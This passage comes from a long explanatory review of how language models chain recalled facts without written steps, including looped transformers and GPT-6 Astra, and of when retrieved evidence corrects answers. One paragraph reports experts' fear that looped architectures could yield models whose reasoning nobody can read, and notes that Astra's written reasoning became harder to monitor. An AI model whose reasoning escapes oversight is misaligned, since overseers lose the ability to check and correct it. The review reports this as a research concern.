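| Llama, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The last two columns cover the chains on which the ordinary network had stayed near chance, so looping fixed most of that failure but not all of it. Looping also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. In the ordinary network, the internal code for an entity found midway through a chain had a similarity of about 0 to the code for the same entity as a word in the question, where 1 means identical in direction. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81.

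Other small-scale studies also found that looping helps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that ordinary transformers trained from scratch struggled to combine facts they had never seen combined, while looped ones managed it. Running more loops at answering time let the looped model follow longer chains than it had trained on, but too many loops made its predictions worse. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that existing looped designs can be slow to train and still generalise imperfectly, but that a modified design reached near-perfect accuracy on symbolic and artificial-language tasks. Looping improves how a network uses the facts it already has, but does not appear to make room for more.

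### Does the network really go hop by hop?

Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that a model finds the bridge entity before the answer. They used Patchscopes, which copies a model's internal state for one word at one layer into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. If it writes "John Lennon", the copied state contained Lennon. Repeating this at every layer shows the earliest layer at which each entity in a chain can be read out.

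On two-hop questions, the results fitted the standard account. In Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 5, in the hidden state for the question's subject, and the answer at about layer 10, in the hidden state for the question's last word. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable before the first bridge entity, at about layer 4 on average compared with nearly layer 6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, and it became more common as chains grew longer.

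They propose instead that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, including candidates for the final answer, and the later layers select among them. When they corrupted parts of the early activity, the probability of the right answer fell, which suggests that this early recall contributes. The effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer chains.

The evidence comes only from questions that two now-old models answered correctly. MQuAKE's questions concern real people and places, so a model may have learned a direct association between the subject of a question and its answer. That association would also make the answer appear before the bridge. The finding counts against a strict hop-by-hop sequence in long chains, but it may partly reflect answers recalled directly, without the intermediate steps. Since no inversion appeared at two hops, the finding does not contradict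 the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues found in their two-hop network.

### Keeping shortcuts out of the test

Direct associations between a question's subject and its answer are a problem for any test of latent reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two facts needed are that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games. But Johansson is American, so her name and the country appear together on many pages, and a model could link the two without considering 1984. It could also answer "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

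Yang and colleagues designed their test, SOCRATES, to exclude questions that a model could answer without combining two facts. They started with about 100,000 questions made from Wikidata facts and searched 4.8 billion documents for any in which the subject and the answer appeared together. Dropping those questions left 7,232. For each model, they then removed the questions it could still answer with the key detail missing, for example when the prompt said only "the year the person was born". They also excluded replies that listed several answers or mentioned the bridge entity, and counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts. The resulting score, latent composability, is in effect 100% minus the compositionality gap.

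| Model (2024) | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |

The overall scores are low mostly because of the mix of questions. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together, or already combined. This fits Zhang and colleagues' later finding that a fact has to appear in chains during training before a network can use it as a second hop. Writers often go from a person or university to a country and then to something else about it, but few go from someone's birth year to that year's Nobel laureate in literature, the chain in 4,484 of the test's questions.

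When Yang and colleagues made a similar set of questions without screening, latent composability was about three times as high. They also found that for 85% of the questions Press and colleagues had used, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of one public training corpus. The early figures for the compositionality gap were therefore probably too low.

Strict screening also discards questions that a model answers by genuine reasoning. A model that did go from Johansson to 1984 to the United States would get no credit. The remaining questions use combinations that hardly anyone writes about, so SOCRATES is better evidence that latent reasoning exists than of how often a model will answer an ordinary two-hop question.

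The clearest sign that language models can combine separately learned facts comes from OLMo 7B. Its training text is public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that certain subjects and answers never appeared together in what the model saw. They examined copies of the model saved during training and found 110 cases in which it knew both facts at some point. In 12 of these, it first learned the two separate facts and later began to answer the combined question, so the ability was rare.

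### Invented facts

Teaching a model invented facts removes the shortcuts. *Lessons* trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 invented chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts. They learned these facts perfectly, but scored no better than chance when they had to answer two-hop questions about them immediately, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

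The result changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked about Scala, for example its release year, referring to it only as Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 64% correctly, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. Because Nadia is invented, no shortcut could explain these correct answers.

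Models could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. *Lessons* leaves open why a real second fact makes such a difference, but the distinction between practised and unpractised facts may explain it. Scala's release year has appeared on the web in many contexts, including some that reach it through another fact, whereas Hay's birthplace appeared only as a fact about Hay. If this explanation is right, the models failed on invented chains for the same reason as the eight-layer network, and chains of real facts should be easier than the results on invented ones suggested.

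### Progress on real facts

The test behind the earlier question about Tesla's age and the elements uses only real facts and is designed to limit shortcuts. The first step in each question is to recall a number, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number or the number of seats a US state has in Congress. That number is then used to identify something unrelated, which may be the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or Oscar in a particular year. Further hops can follow, such as the state's motto or the winner's birth year. Few people would have written these combinations down, and always giving the most common answer scores below 5%.

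| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Not every new release improved, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. These percentages are plain accuracy, so a model can also score lower because it lacks one of the facts. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly, to 53%.

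Gemini's figures are less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. The tester wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would go straight to the answer, and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden and inflated the score.

### Filler, sums and chains

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro score higher on multi-hop questions when filler tokens, which are text that adds no information, follow the question. Placing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. It raised Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

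Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute, and the final position can draw on all of them. It does not add layers, so it does not lengthen the sequence of dependent steps. The extra positions may let the network try the same lookup in several places, though the test does not show why filler works.

Sums such as uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death clearly show the difference between parallel and sequential lookup, because a network can look up the two numbers independently. In January 2023, a forecaster chose this sum as a test of whether models would be able to combine facts without written steps by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

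On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the tester asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. Naming an element from its number is presumably easy for both models, but the network cannot begin this lookup until it has finished the addition, when few layers remain. Models were also better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of hops, though the gap was smaller than the tester expected.

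### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, another researcher compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. The prompts told the models to give the answer as their first word, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning in any of each model's 540 replies.

One group of questions tests the effect of lengthening the chain. The shortest version asks about Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces "Belgrade" with a description that takes one more lookup to resolve.

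| The airport serves… | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably comes from the extra step rather than a gap in Astra's knowledge. The researcher put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

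This is a small test. One person wrote the prompts, several are variants of one another, and the versions in the table are among those the researcher found most instructive. Twenty or fifty repetitions of one question measure how consistently a model answers it, but are weak evidence of how it would do on a broad sample. However, because the questions were new, Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

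*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports similar results on a larger set of 37 benchmarks that leave models no room for written reasoning. On a task called n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops, Astra answered every question correctly, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. If the task supplies the links in the prompt, as its name suggests, it measures chaining without recall. Filler also raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points.

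### Why Astra improved

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped transformers in Astra, and that several AI safety experts feared other companies would follow and eventually produce models whose reasoning nobody could read. The researcher who wrote the 24 prompts thinks looping may also explain Astra's results. A looped network gets several chances to retrieve facts held in its early layers, and it can carry far more information between passes than a single written word holds.

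OpenAI's staff have offered a different account, though none of them were discussing this test. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that improved pretraining is making models much smarter even when they do no written reasoning. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak also credited greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture, but he was explaining why Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The person who wrote the 24 prompts objects that "more intelligent" does not name a mechanism, since something specific must allow the network to retrieve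 more facts in sequence.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka takes a position in between, arguing that reusing layers adds hidden computation but that making the model larger would too.

Looping could still be the cause despite Pachocki's figure. Zhang and colleagues built a looped network that performed eight layers of computation, the same as their ordinary one, and it did far better on unpractised facts. Looping can therefore help without adding depth, at least in a small network. But Astra differs from Sol in more than its architecture, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the loops. Settling the question would require comparing two models with the same depth and training text, one looped and one not.

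### Small models, even with the facts in front of them

Smaller models still largely lack latent chaining, the ability to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with between 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of web text. One test gave each model three people's birth years, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for the birth year of someone like Bob. The prompt contained all the information needed, in seven short sentences.

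Guessing among the three years gives a score of 33.3%, and nearly every model scored within five points of that. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%. A model would get that score if it followed the chain about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Even this advantage mostly vanished when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. The same models had almost no trouble when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so the extra hop caused the failures.

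Opus 4.5 followed two- and three-hop chains perfectly, and four-hop chains more than 75% of the time, when given tables of all the possible links and several repetitions of the question. Because the prompt contained the facts, this test doesn't measure recall from the weights and isn't directly comparable to the Astra results, but it does show how wide the range of results is.

Allen-Zhu's models may have been limited by more than their size, because they had only general training on web text, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. He recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the training text from early on, because skills missing at the end of general training can be hard to add later. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found about practised facts.

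### Writing out the chain

Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty. On the SOCRATES questions for which GPT-4o knew both facts, Yang and colleagues found that it answered 92.8% correctly when it could write out the steps and 7.6% when it could not. With written steps, its performance also varied much less between countries and years, and it almost never failed on a question that it had answered correctly without them. In the experiments with invented facts, models also did well on unseen chains once they could write down the intermediate fact, such as who Russ's spouse was.

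Once a model has written the bridge entity, it can start the next hop from its lowest layers. It then no longer matters where the model stores each fact or whether it has ever used that fact in a chain. Looping has a similar effect inside the network, but a written step also leaves a record that a reader can check.

The remaining factor is recall. A model that can recall both facts for 81% of two-hop questions, and combines them as well as GPT-4o did, would correctly answer about 75% of the questions with written steps and 6% without them.

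For rare facts, the limit is much tighter. The WikiProfile study of single facts gives a rough idea of how much. With thinking, which also helps a model recall single facts, Gemini 3 Pro knew about 95% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and about 79% of those from the least-viewed. If a chain consisted entirely of one kind or the other, and the errors were independent, the model would have every fact it needed this often:

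| Hops | Facts from the most-viewed pages | Facts from the least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 79% |
| Two | 90% | 62% |
| Three | 86% | 49% |
| Four | 82% | 38% |

These estimates are probably low, because WikiProfile required recall in both directions, while a chain needs each fact in only one. A model that writes out its reasoning may also notice that a bridge entity makes no sense and try another. Even so, a gap of 16 points on single facts grows to more than 40 over four hops. Starting accuracy is even lower for specialised questions like those in CORTEX.

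Latent chaining still matters for models that write out their reasoning. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can take two hops within each written step needs fewer steps to reach the same answer, which saves time and money. Such a model also leaves some of the links unwritten, so a reader checking its reasoning may not find a mistaken fact.

Asking for each fact in a separate conversation, as with the two rivers, shows whether a wrong answer came from recalling a fact or from combining the facts. If a model correctly gives both Tesla's age at death and the name of element 86 but still fails the full question, asking it to write out the steps will probably fix the error. If it gets the age wrong, it needs a source that states the correct age.

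## When retrieved facts correct an answer

Evidence raises a model's overall accuracy when it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.

Let *a* be a model's closed-book accuracy. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of its wrong answers that become right once it has the evidence, and *h* the corruption rate, the share of its right answers that it loses. Then:

accuracy with evidence = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

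The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that the evidence corrects. Evidence raises accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*c* > *ah*, or equivalently when *a* < *c* / (*c* + *h*).

Suppose evidence corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 8% of its right ones. A model that scores 90% closed-book loses 7.2 points and gains 4, so its accuracy falls to about 87%. A model that scores 30% loses 2.4 points and gains 28, so its accuracy rises to about 56%. At these rates, evidence lowers accuracy for models that score above about 83% closed-book and raises it for those below. The stronger model loses accuracy even though evidence is five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it has nine right answers for every wrong one.

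Measuring *c* and *h* requires asking each question with and without the retrieved facts and comparing the paired results. Many papers publish only the two accuracies, which show the net change. Dividing the net gain by (1 − *a*) gives the lowest possible correction rate, because any right answers the model lost must have been offset by additional corrections.

### PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions made from Wikidata facts. Each question follows one of 16 templates, such as who directed a film or where a person was born. The researchers measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, and sampled popular subjects more heavily so that obscure ones would not dominate the set.

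Ten models first answered the questions without retrieved text. GPT-3, the strongest, answered about 35% correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo 6B, a much smaller model, answered 15% of those correctly. Larger models did better mostly on popular subjects. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every question template, with exceptions such as the country a place is in, which a model can often guess from the name.

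The researchers then added one Wikipedia paragraph to each question. They chose the paragraph with Contriever, a search program that uses a neural network to match questions to text. The table shows what happened to GPT-3's answers, as shares of all questions.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

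The correction rate is 17 / 66, or 26%, and the corruption rate is 10 / 34, or 29%. Retrieval still raised accuracy by 7 points, because GPT-3's closed-book answers were wrong nearly twice as often as they were right. At these rates, retrieval would stop raising accuracy once closed-book accuracy reached about 47%.

The results by popularity fit this calculation. Retrieval clearly helped with less popular subjects, but models did as well or better from memory on popular ones. The number of page views at which memory catches up with retrieval differs between templates. It is lower for larger models because they reliably remember facts about less popular subjects than smaller models do.

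The search step limited how many answers the retrieved paragraph could correct. The paragraph contained the right answer for 31% of the questions that GPT-3 had got wrong from memory, compared with 63% of those it had got right. GPT-3 corrected about 74% of its errors when the paragraph contained the answer, and under 5% when it didn't. For example, GPT-3 first named the wrong director for the film *The White Suit*, then correctly named Lazar Ristovski after reading a paragraph about him. Occasionally, GPT-3 corrected an answer by luck. Asked which country Pierre is in, it first answered France, then changed its answer to the United States after reading a paragraph about an American basketball player named Pierre. The new answer is right because Pierre is the capital of South Dakota.

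### Retrieving only for unpopular subjects

The PopQA researchers used the crossover to decide when to retrieve, a method they called adaptive retrieval. The system retrieves if a subject's popularity is below a threshold and otherwise relies on memory. They set a threshold for each template by trying every value on 75% of the questions and keeping the most accurate, then tested the thresholds on the remaining 25%. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

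The best version used GPT-3 with Contriever's paragraphs and with passages that GPT-3 wrote before answering. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. A system that always chose correctly between GPT-3's plain closed-book answer and its answer with Contriever's paragraph would have scored 51%, the sum of the three cells in the table where at least one answer was right.

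Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of running GPT-3 on PopQA by up to half, because the model processed fewer paragraphs. It did little for models below 10 billion parameters, which recalled so few facts that the best threshold triggered retrieval almost every time. On EntityQuestions, where most subjects are obscure, it cut the cost by 15% without improving accuracy.

Setting the rule's thresholds requires questions with known answers for each template, and questions from real users do not come sorted into templates. Page views also change over time and are only a rough guide to how often a subject appeared in a model's training data.

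More recent studies show the same pattern with newer models. In *ADAM* (2025), a test of biographical knowledge, GPT-4's closed-book accuracy was about 65% for the least popular people and above 90% for the most popular. Retrieval raised most of the proprietary models' scores above 95%. It also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from under 40% to well above 70% on people of medium and high popularity. Retrieval narrowed the accuracy gap between famous and obscure people but did not close it.

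*Co-LMLM* (2026) tests a model of only 360 million parameters that decides when to look something up. The model answered 50.6% of 1,399 PopQA questions correctly. Forcing a lookup on every question corrected 101 wrong answers (about 15% of them) but made 63 right answers wrong (about 9%), for a net gain of under 3 points. These rates compare forced lookups with the model's own choices, so they understate how much retrieval adds to memory alone. In a sample of 45 errors, the search failed to return the answer in 32, the model did not look for it in 12, and the model misused a correct result in one.

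### CRAG

PopQA tests single facts and scores each answer as right or wrong. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of questions and lets models decline to answer. It was built largely at Meta and has 4,409 questions on finance, sport, music, film and general subjects. The last column of the table marks the question types on which *CRAG* reports lower scores, either for a basic retrieval system or for commercial products such as ChatGPT Plus and Copilot Pro.

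| Question type | Share | Example | Harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 27% | A person's birth date | |
| Simple with a condition | 16% | A share price on a given date | |
| Comparison | 12% | Whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing first | |
| False premise | 12% | The title of Taylor Swift's rap album, which does not exist | Basic systems |
| Aggregation | 11% | How many Oscars Meryl Streep has won | Commercial systems |
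| Multi-hop | 9% | Who acted in Ang Lee's latest film | Commercial systems |
| Set | 9% | All the continents in the southern hemisphere | Basic systems |
| Heavy post-processing | 4% | How many days Thurgood Marshall was a Supreme Court justice | Both |

Comparison questions do not stand out as difficult for either group, perhaps because a system that finds nothing useful can still guess between two names.

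Yang and colleagues graded answers with a truthfulness score. Human graders gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. Judge models merged the first two categories, so the automatic score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The net score on AA-Omniscience is calculated the same way. Yang and colleagues prompted the tested models to say "I don't know" when unsure.

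The researchers provided evidence in three forms: five web pages, five web pages plus results from a knowledge graph, and 50 web pages plus the graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. These are the automatic results for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Evidence | Right | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 |
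| 5 web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7 |
| 5 web pages and graph | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 16.2 |
| 50 web pages and graph | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 |

With the most evidence, GPT-4 Turbo gave 10 more right answers per 100 questions than it did without retrieval, but it also gave about 17 more wrong ones and declined 27 fewer questions. Retrieval therefore raised its accuracy but lowered its truthfulness score, which treats a wrong answer as worse than a declined one. If declined questions count as wrong, the 10-point gain in accuracy implies that retrieval corrected at least 15% of the answers that were wrong without it.

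The benefit of retrieval again depended on the subject's popularity. For 1,984 questions built from the knowledge graph, the researchers labelled each question's subject as head (most popular), torso or tail (least popular). Without retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness score was 21 on head questions, 11 on torso and 8 on tail. Simple retrieval raised the score by 7 points on torso and 6 on tail, but lowered it by 4 on head.

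Basic retrieval raised truthfulness by about 3 points on average across the three popularity groups, but overall truthfulness fell by 6.6 points. The popularity groups cover only 45% of CRAG. Annotators wrote the remaining questions based on what users might search for. If the test sample had the same mix, truthfulness on those questions must have dropped by roughly 14 points. The popularity figures are a fair guide to which subjects benefit from retrieval, but they make basic retrieval look better than it was overall.

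Yang and colleagues estimated that the 50 web pages contained the needed facts for 85% of all questions. But GPT-4 Turbo could read only about 4,000 tokens of web text, so for over 30% of questions the answer was in the search results but not in the text the model could read.

Five commercial systems with their own search engines did far better. The best, Copilot Pro, scored 50.6 for truthfulness in human grading and answered 17.9% of questions wrongly. All five have since had several successors, so CRAG's scores are now mainly of historical interest.

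### FACTS

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for more recent models. This Google benchmark includes a set of closed-book questions, called Parametric, and another set, called Search, for which every model gets the same web search tool.

| Model | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
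| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The two columns come from different questions, so the differences between them (43 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7 for Gemini 3 Pro) don't measure how much search corrected the models' answers, even though they fit what the break-even rule would predict.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes 2,104 Parametric questions, each asking for one fact that appears in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of the American detective series *The Rockford Files*. The questions reflect what users search for, but Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five open models had all failed to answer closed-book.

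Most of the 1,884 Search questions need several facts. About half (932) are two-hop questions from Wikipedia, and 356 follow longer paths through Google's knowledge graph. Another 268 require combining several documents, such as one asking for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. Human raters wrote the other 328 to be hard to answer with a single search. Cheng and colleagues then removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search.

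Because of that last filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed every remaining question closed-book, so its 60.0% score with search gives a correction rate of about 60%. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the model might have answered a few of these questions correctly on a second closed-book attempt. The filter also removed every question Flash had answered correctly, so this result can't be used to estimate its corruption rate.

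Before filtering the two-hop questions, the researchers tested them on Gemini models available at the time, with and without search. Search raised accuracy only from 30% to 38%, which implies that it corrected at least 11% of the answers that were wrong without it.

Search brought the models closer together in accuracy on the questions they attempted. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 88.2% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 87.6%, compared with 35.5% and 77.6% on the Parametric set. Claude's overall accuracy on Search was lower because it declined 16.9% of the questions, while Gemini declined 4.4%. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Parametric score in the table but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search, so using a search tool is partly a separate skill from remembering facts.

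According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both sets in March 2026, with 78.9% on Parametric (2.5 points above Gemini 3 Pro) and 85.6% on Search (1.8 points above). These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

### What the evidence has to contain

A comparison needs both values and a chain needs every link, so partial evidence is worth different amounts depending on the question.

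Suppose a model recalls any given fact 30% of the time, perfectly reads whatever it receives, and writes out its steps. When it compares two values, it guesses right 75% of the time if it has only one of them and 50% if it has neither, as in the earlier river calculation. It fails a two-hop question if either fact is missing.

| Facts supplied | Comparison | Two-hop chain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 9% |
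| One | 82.5% | 30% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

For the comparison question, each supplied fact adds 17.5 points. For the multi-hop question, the first supplied fact adds 21 points and the second adds 70. When the subject is rare, a search that finds all but one link of a chain therefore misses most of the benefit.

*M³-VQA* (2026) found a similar pattern with image questions. It supplied the correct evidence for none, some or all of the steps in two kinds of question, one about four separate entities and one with three sequential hops. Accuracy rose with each addition of evidence, and it rose most when the evidence became complete or nearly complete, especially for the sequential questions.

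Evidence for a comparison question is easier to find because the question names both things being compared, as in whether the Breg or the Krka is shorter. A multi-hop question may not name the subject of the page that answers it. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) quotes one that asks which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer is on a page about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names, so a filter that checks each passage against the original question can easily discard that page. In the study's sample from HotpotQA, 502 of 700 questions had exactly one relevant paragraph containing the answer, so a system that discards that paragraph will often get the question wrong.

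*Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) compared two ways of ranking candidates for the second document on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by similarity to the question and by similarity to the bridge entity found in the first document. It scored each by the probability that the right document ranks above a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison questions, ranking by the question scored 0.65 higher. For two types of chain question, ranking by the bridge entity scored 0.11 and 0.12 higher. Ranking by the question scored higher on average across all questions, but only because nearly half of them were comparisons.

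A chain therefore usually needs several searches, as with the Tesla question, and a wrong answer at one step misdirects the next. A model that remembers the bridge entity can skip a step. For example, if it knows that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer, it can search for her directly, even if it can't recall the final answer.

### How often searches find everything

One search often misses some of the evidence for a multi-hop question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) searched a collection of documents for the facts behind 2,255 questions. The top ten results contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. Even with 25 results, fewer than half the questions had complete evidence, and coverage was nearly complete only at 200 results. *DocHop-QA* (2025) found the same problem with scientific documents, where the search system it describes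 most fully returned every needed snippet in its top five results for 39% of questions.

These figures can understate how much useful evidence a system retrieved, since they count only passages that annotators marked. In *π-CoT* (2025), a system answered 25 questions correctly without finding any marked article, and in 24 of those cases the answer appeared in another passage it had retrieved.

Searching step by step recovers much of what a single search misses. *HyperProve* (2026) tests a system that uses the answer to each sub-question to expand the next search. When limited to ten passages, it found 82% of the needed passages on the multi-hop question set MuSiQue, 96% on HotpotQA and 98% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was 7 to 15 points above the best competing step-by-step systems. Its searches after the first hop added 41 points of coverage on average, compared with about 26 for two of the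 competitors.

### Answers with all, some or none of the facts

Complete evidence can correct almost every error when the task is to find facts and compare them. The CORTEX scores for comparison questions, with and without both documents, imply that the documents corrected at least 92% of GPT-5.4's errors and at least 66% of the older GPT-4o's.

The gains are smaller when the set of passages is incomplete. π-CoT uses the programming language Prolog to help break a question into smaller queries, and searches for each one. The table shows its scores, out of 100, by how much of the marked evidence its searches found.

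| Question set | All passages found | Some found |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 73.0 | 55.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79.8 | 56.3 |
| MuSiQue | 56.4 | 28.1 |

Missing passages do not explain the whole gap. The researchers grouped the questions by what π-CoT found, but two other methods also scored 12 to 15 points higher on the first HotpotQA group than on the second. Questions with easily found evidence are probably easier in other ways too.

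The same caution applies to *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which studied multi-hop science questions. Among runs in which the retrieved text poorly supported the model's intermediate answers, accuracy was 30.6% when the system had covered few of the links and 66.7% when it had covered most. A link also counts as covered if it appears in one of the model's own intermediate answers, so some may have come from the model's memory.

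A fairer test gives the same model the same questions with different evidence. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters this way on 2WikiMultiHopQA, giving them either the full set of documents or only the passages that a simple word-matching search selected.

| Model | Full documents | Retrieved passages |
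|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.549 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.560 | 0.400 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.537 | 0.395 |

Models scored 14 to 17 points higher with the full documents than with the retrieved passages, even though they had more irrelevant text to read. Failures to locate the evidence accounted for 41% to 44% of outcomes with the retrieved passages and at most 10% with the full documents. The researchers note that they tested a simple search method and that better ones might close the gap.

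Models can still answer incorrectly when given exactly the evidence they need. On DocHop-QA, a model scored 10.2 with the question alone and 48.5 with exactly the snippets it needed, while people with the full documents scored 58.6. Much of the remaining difficulty lay in combining the snippets. *BRIDGE* (2026), which trains models to search, gives a simpler example, a question asking whether the Battle of Hürtgen Forest or the Battle of Pusan Perimeter lasted longer. A rival system retrieved relevant facts but still chose Pusan, the shorter battle. The trained system found both durations and chose correctly.

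*IRB* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It found that frontier models are already highly reliable when the search returns correct evidence, and it recommends that developers improve the search first. The disagreement may come from differences in the questions, since reading a fact from a passage is easier than building an answer from snippets in several documents.

### Text or a knowledge graph

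*Beyond Chains* (2025) compared giving a model facts as knowledge graph entries with turning those entries into sentences first, using 1,000 questions from a set designed for knowledge graphs. The model's top answer was right for 66.8% of questions with the entries and 63.4% with the sentences. On comparison questions, the figures were 34.0% and 30.0%. Sentences did better on questions asking for the largest or earliest of something, at 41.0% against 35.9%.

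In the study's examples, it mattered more which facts the system kept. One comparison question required information about Italy, the region of Lazio and the Province of Rome. A method that followed a single chain through the graph kept only Italy, while one that explored several paths in parallel kept all three.

Graphs are more useful for finding connected facts than for presenting them. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on questions with different numbers of hops. Its benchmark, HybridRAG-Bench, draws on recent scientific papers. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the benchmark's questions about artificial intelligence.

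| Evidence | One hop | Multi-hop | Difficult multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| Retrieved text | 53.6% | 41.8% | 29.3% |
| Directly linked graph facts | 34.0% | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| Text and directly linked facts | 58.8% | 42.2% | 32.2% |
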